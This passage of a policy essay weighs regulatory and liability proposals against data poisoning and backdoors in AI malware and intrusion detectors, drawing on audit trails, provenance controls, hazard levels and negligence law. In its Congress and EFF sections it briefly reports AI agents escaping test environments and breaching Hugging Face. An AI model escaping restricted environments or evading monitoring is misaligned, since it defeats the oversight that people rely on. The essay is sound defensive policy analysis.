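1. Anticipate and mitigate large-scale harm.
2. Use diverse strategies that are unlikely to fail together.
3. Choose methods that still work as AI systems grow in number and complexity.
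4. Keep exploring and evaluating new strategies.
5. Give more weight to worst-case outcomes in cost-benefit analysis.

Kolt defends the first principle by arguing that prevention is often cheaper than repair, that it keeps later choices open, and that compensation cannot undo some harms. David Collingridge described a dilemma for this approach in 1980: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people depend on the technology and change is expensive. This dilemma largely does not apply to poisoning, because the attacks are already well known.

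The second principle is more useful here. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both learned from the same malware samples, they may miss the same attacks, and up to 10% could get past both. A customer who buys two products for safety would need to know where each one's training data came from.

Under the third principle, Kolt criticises laws that rely on people to oversee AI systems, because human oversight becomes too expensive when systems are fast and numerous. Kolt would rather invest in automated auditing. This suits network security, where there is too much traffic for people to inspect, but an automated auditor is another model that somebody could poison or manipulate.

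Kolt suggests experimenting, under these principles, with a market in which private auditors compete for AI companies' business while the government sets the goals. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward lenient auditors, since the companies choose whom to hire. The government would therefore have to check the auditors' work. Even an honest auditor might use polluted test data, as AV-Test did in 2013.

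The fifth principle can change a decision, as an invented example shows. An audit costs €200,000 a year and would prevent a disaster costing €100 million, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected benefit is:

0.001 × €100 million = €100,000

Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a regulator would not require the audit. If it counted the disaster at three times its cost, it would put the benefit at €300,000 and require the audit. But if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the benefit is only €30,000 even with the extra weight. Few real poisoning attacks are on record, so a regulator could not say with confidence which probability is closer to the truth.

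Kolt presents the principles as a starting point and supports them mainly with comparisons to finance, public health and other regulated fields. These comparisons are good reasons to want several kinds of safeguard, but they don't show which test a regulator should require a malware detector to pass.

### Accountability for automated cyber defence

Purna Putra (2025) deals directly with AI security systems, especially those that block traffic or isolate computers without waiting for a person. Purna Putra recommends impact assessments before and during use, human involvement in decisions, and limited legal status for "algorithmic agents". Purna Putra also calls for audit trails containing decision logs, response protocols and records of model versions, and discusses boards that would investigate AI failures as aviation boards investigate crashes.

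The audit trail would help most against poisoning. If the detection company had kept each version of its model, it could have run the attacker's traffic through the versions before and after the March retraining and seen when the detector stopped flagging it. A review board could then have published the method so that competitors could search their own data.

Human involvement helps more with false alarms than with missed attacks. Purna Putra imagines an intrusion detector that mistakes a lawful data transfer for an attack and cuts off a hospital's database, delaying treatment. A poisoner could cause such an error deliberately, much as somebody made Microsoft's antivirus software block harmless programs. A person who had to approve the shutdown might prevent the harm. In the earlier hypothetical, however, the detector raised no alarm, so a person would have had nothing to approve.

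The proposal to give algorithms legal status is the weakest. An algorithm has no money to compensate anyone, so somebody would have to fund or insure it. A legislature could require the company to carry that insurance directly, without creating a new kind of legal person that the company might blame.

Purna Putra opens with the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and wrongly claims that AI ordered the shutdown. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee the following month that an employee had found a ransom note and that a control-room supervisor had ordered the pipeline shut down to contain the attack. The case is therefore evidence about how people respond to ransomware, not about autonomous defence.

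The article also states that the EU's AI Act treats autonomous cyber defence systems as high-risk, although the Act leaves out most AI security systems. Audit trails could still be a good idea despite these errors, but without Colonial Pipeline the article has no real example of an automated defence causing serious harm.

### Planning for poisoning that succeeds

In recommendations to governments and the people in charge of important public systems, Hershkovitz says agencies should require provenance and integrity controls when a dataset or model is created as well as when it is deployed. They should also run exercises in which analysts and decision-makers receive plausible but unreliable AI outputs. Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to prepare procedures for working when nobody is sure which outputs to trust.

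Earlier controls address what Hershkovitz calls fragmented responsibility. One organisation publishes a dataset, another trains a model on it and a third builds a product, and each may assume that somebody else has checked the data. If the publisher had to document the data's origin, the other two would at least have a record to check.

A practical advantage of the exercises is that they don't depend on detecting poison. A telephone company could rehearse what to do if it learned that its detector had missed one attacker for an unknown period: which logs to save first, which older model to use, and whom to warn. It could find out during the exercise that it deletes its logs after 180 days. The exercises take staff time and cause some disruption. A private company has less reason than an army to spend money on them, so a regulator might have to require them for essential services.

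### Proposals in the US Congress

Congress named data poisoning in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act, but that section concerns systems the Pentagon acquires. The civilian proposals of 2026 mostly address instead the danger of powerful AI agents breaking out of tests or attacking other people's computers.

Members of both parties introduced an "AI Kill Switch" bill within 48 hours of the news in July that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In an October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for mandatory federal standards and independent testing of AI models, including tests of whether a model can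 escape a restricted environment (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and specify safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies.

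These proposals would do little about a malware or intrusion detector that has been poisoned. A hazard scale ranks models by the harm they could cause. An ordinary detector cannot design a weapon or attack a network, so it would probably fall below the lowest level, even though its customers rely on it to prevent harm. A kill switch would not help either, since nobody would use it before discovering the fault, and switching off the detector would leave its customers with less protection. An examiner inside a frontier developer could inspect its controls on training data, and this might protect products built on its models, but only if the safeguards for the models' hazard level included such controls.

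In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI makes a broader proposal that would bind the company itself. It asks governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users of AI to secure the systems they control. That wording could cover both the detection company and the hospital. It would still need a definition of "secure" that covered training on data from strangers, because the detection company had controlled access to its systems and accepted the false records through an ordinary account.

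### Making somebody liable

Like the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy sought to give software companies a financial reason to take care, by proposing legislation to make them liable for insecure products. As the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* recounts, the strategy placed responsibility on those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", rather than on end users or the developers of open-source components. In the hypothetical, the detection company would bear that responsibility.

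The strategy acknowledged that even the best development practices cannot prevent every flaw, and proposed a safe harbour for companies that followed recognised practices. For poisoning, a safe harbour could protect companies that recorded who supplied each part of their data and tested each new model. But a company might take only the measures the safe harbour listed, even after attackers had found a way around those measures.

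A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable company would have done. According to an article in Lawfare, this standard works poorly where experts disagree, and software developers have never settled what counts as reasonable practice, but official guidelines could help courts decide. The British and American security codes could serve as such guidelines in poisoning cases, at least for basic steps such as recording sources.

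Courts could also make claims easier to prove. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes several existing options in American law:

- Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of fault. Dickinson considers it a workable option for physical injuries caused by AI.
- *Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that normally happens only through negligence. It helped in litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, in which an expert could not identify the precise software fault.
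- A proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task.

These approaches fit poisoning unevenly. Under strict liability, an injured patient would still struggle to prove causation, as under the EU directive. *Res ipsa loquitur* is less promising, because even a careful company's detector misses some attacks. Diamantis's test could excuse a poisoned detector altogether. The detector in the hypothetical performed as well as before against everyone except one attacker, so its average record might be better than its competitors'.

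Better records would help under any of these rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends comprehensive safety documentation for frontier AI and argues that it would benefit both developers and other stakeholders. The same argument applies to smaller security products, because without records of a company's data and models, neither side in a dispute could show whether the company had been careless.

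### What would have changed in the hypothetical

| Proposal | Probable effect on the poisoned detector |
|---|---|
| Comiter's assessment before deployment | The hospital might have bought a second detection method |
| Kolt's diverse safeguards | A detector trained on different data might have caught the attacker |
| Purna Putra's audit trails | The company could have traced the fault faster, once it knew of one |
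| Purna Putra's legal status for algorithms | None |
| Hershkovitz's early provenance controls | The company might have questioned the January records, and could have removed them quickly |
| Hershkovitz's exercises | Customers would have been readier to respond in November |
| Hazard levels for frontier models | None, because the detector is not a frontier model |
| Liability for insecure software | More reason for the company to keep records and commission audits |

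Only the provenance controls might have stopped the attack in January. The company could have checked whether the small business behind the account existed before training on its records. A determined attacker could still have registered a real business, but that would have taken more time and money.

Regular audits would have limited the damage instead. Suppose an auditor visits every T months and has a chance q of finding the fault each time. If the fault can start at any point between visits and each audit is an independent attempt, the average wait for discovery is:

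T/2 + T(1 − q)/q

The first term is the average wait for the next audit, and the second is the extra time lost to audits that miss the fault. With an audit every three months and a 50% chance that each one finds the fault, finding it takes an average of 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 months, which is shorter than the eight months in the hypothetical. With a 10% chance, it takes an average of 28.5 months. It would take even longer if the auditor repeated the same test, since a test that missed the fault once would probably miss it again.

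The value of a duty to audit therefore depends heavily on how good the tests are. For targeted poisoning, the probability of detection, q, may be very low, because ordinary test sets do not contain the attacker's chosen files or traffic.

### The case against future-proofing the law

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, opposes most attempts to "future-proof" the law. Dickinson argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation has often aged badly. In Dickinson's view, lawmakers would do better to rely on general law, such as negligence, fraud and contract, and let courts apply it to new facts.

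Part of Dickinson's argument, which follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that the information needed to write a good rule is scattered among many people, and that some of it does not exist until they face a choice. For example, a security company learns from its customers how many false alarms they will tolerate to catch more attacks. A hospital and a telephone company may tolerate different numbers, and a legislator cannot work out one correct number for both.

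Regulators also have an incentive to be too cautious. Dickinson gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which gets much more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. A regulator that had to approve every retrained malware detector would have the same incentive. Its responsibility would be obvious if it approved a poisoned model, but harder to see if malware spread while customers waited for it to approve an update.

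Dickinson adds that large companies are likely to shape the rules in their own favour, and that detailed rules are slow to change. A rule about poisoning could easily become obsolete. For example, a legal limit based on the share of poisoned data in the SpamBayes experiments would not have covered later attacks that need far less.

Dickinson's main cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prosecutors and employers stretched to cover ordinary computer use until *Van Buren*. The Act shows how vague wording can threaten innocent people. But its damage offence probably covers poisoning because Congress worded it generally instead of listing the attacks known at the time. This supports Dickinson's preference for general rules, though it also shows that a legislature can write them.

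Dickinson's argument is weaker as a case for waiting until harm occurs. Dickinson trusts courts because they decide real disputes with known facts, but poisoning can hide those facts until customers have deleted the logs that would prove them. A duty to keep certain records would preserve the evidence courts need, and it would not require lawmakers to predict how AI will develop.

Tech Policy Press' *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* argues that waiting a decade for federal agreement would protect established companies, not newcomers. It also argues that cybersecurity matured by turning good practice into adaptable standards, and that engineers work well within clear limits. This is a fair reply to the claim that every rule stifles innovation, but it does not answer Dickinson's point about lobbying, because established companies can benefit from bad rules as well as from none.

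### Relying on established security practice

In *EFF to Lawmakers*, the EFF's Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue more narrowly that new legislation should address immediate, demonstrated risks and close gaps in existing law. They say familiar measures could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach, particularly stronger monitoring and sandboxing (running a program in isolation from other systems). McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, add that developers didn't notice most of the recent incidents until long afterwards because monitoring was inadequate.

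This argument is persuasive about escaping agents. If companies have neglected basic precautions, a law requiring those precautions will probably do more good than one requiring new ones. It also avoids punishing companies for dangers that may never arise.

Isolation offers less protection against poisoning, because a spam filter that accepted no outside mail would have nothing to learn from. But several defences against poisoning are established practice too: engineers have long kept audit logs and tested new software alongside the old version, as Bursztein advises for new models. At least one attack, on Microsoft in 2013, has also demonstrated the risk. A duty to keep records and compare models could therefore meet the EFF's test, while a licensing scheme for every AI security product would be much harder to justify.

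Musser and colleagues objected in 2023 that knowledge of AI vulnerabilities was still too immature for sweeping liability rules, since experts could not yet say which defences a careful company should use. After further research, scanners can now find many backdoors but still miss some kinds of trigger.

No company could therefore prove that it had complied with a law requiring its models to be free of poison. As with evasion, lawmakers can more sensibly require a company to take specified steps, and judge it on whether it took them. The weakness of such rules is that inspectors may end up checking paperwork, as China's assessors do when they look at plans for finding backdoors.

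### The cost to small developers

Many of these duties have fixed costs. A €200,000 annual audit would take 0.02% of revenue from a company that earns €1 billion and 10% from one that earns €2 million. The smaller company might leave the market, and its customers might then depend on the same few detectors as everyone else. That would undermine Kolt's second principle, because one successful attack could affect more organisations at once.

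A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball deals with this by applying transparency duties only to the largest AI developers. Illinois uses a revenue threshold for the same purpose. But company size is a poor guide for security products, because a company with ten employees may protect a power station. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act uses a better measure by classifying products partly by how much others depend on their security.

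*Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommends that some AI accountability measures be compulsory and "pegged to risk". For AI security systems, the basic duty could be to record the source of training data and keep old versions of the model, which costs little. Companies whose products protect hospitals or power networks could also have to commission audits, while the maker of a small spam filter for home users would have only the basic duty.

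Even scaled duties have to be clear. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites research showing that companies invest less in security when they are unsure what the law requires. It favours stable legal definitions, backed by technical standards, over prescriptive mandates. It also observes that Singapore's reliance on standards has left monitoring gaps even at organisations that formally adopted them, so someone would still have to check what companies do in practice.

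### Sandboxes and review clauses

Regulators could use a sandbox to learn which duties are worth imposing. Security companies would volunteer copies of their detectors, and researchers would plant harmless backdoors in some of them without telling the auditors which. The share of backdoors the auditors found would estimate q, the chance of success in the formula above. A compulsory audit would be a waste of money for most companies if the auditors found 5%, but easy to defend if they found 60%. The companies would also learn how many false alarms the tests produced.

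Researchers running such a trial would be unlikely to invent every trick a real attacker might use, and companies with good controls would be more willing to volunteer than careless ones. The estimate would therefore probably be too high, but it would still be better to write a law with that estimate than with none.

The government would need staff who could run the trial and act on the results. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, advises governments to build agencies that can adapt quickly and to enforce existing laws better. It also advises them not to put too much weight on any one risk before there is ample evidence. This advice is close to what Guston meant by anticipation, though Mercatus is more cautious about new rules.

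Review clauses are meant to keep rules from becoming outdated. Kolt criticises the AI Act's procedure for updating its list of high-risk uses as cumbersome, and suggests that regulators review the list periodically using current technical knowledge. A stronger clause would make a testing requirement expire after a set period, perhaps five years, unless the regulator could show that the tests were finding faults. That would answer part of Dickinson's complaint, because obsolete rules would no longer stay in force through neglect.

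An expiry date also has a drawback, because a company that expects a duty to disappear may put off buying the equipment to meet it. This is the uncertainty ICLE warns about. Lawmakers could limit the problem by letting only the detailed testing rules expire and making the duty to keep records permanent, since records will stay useful whatever attackers do next.
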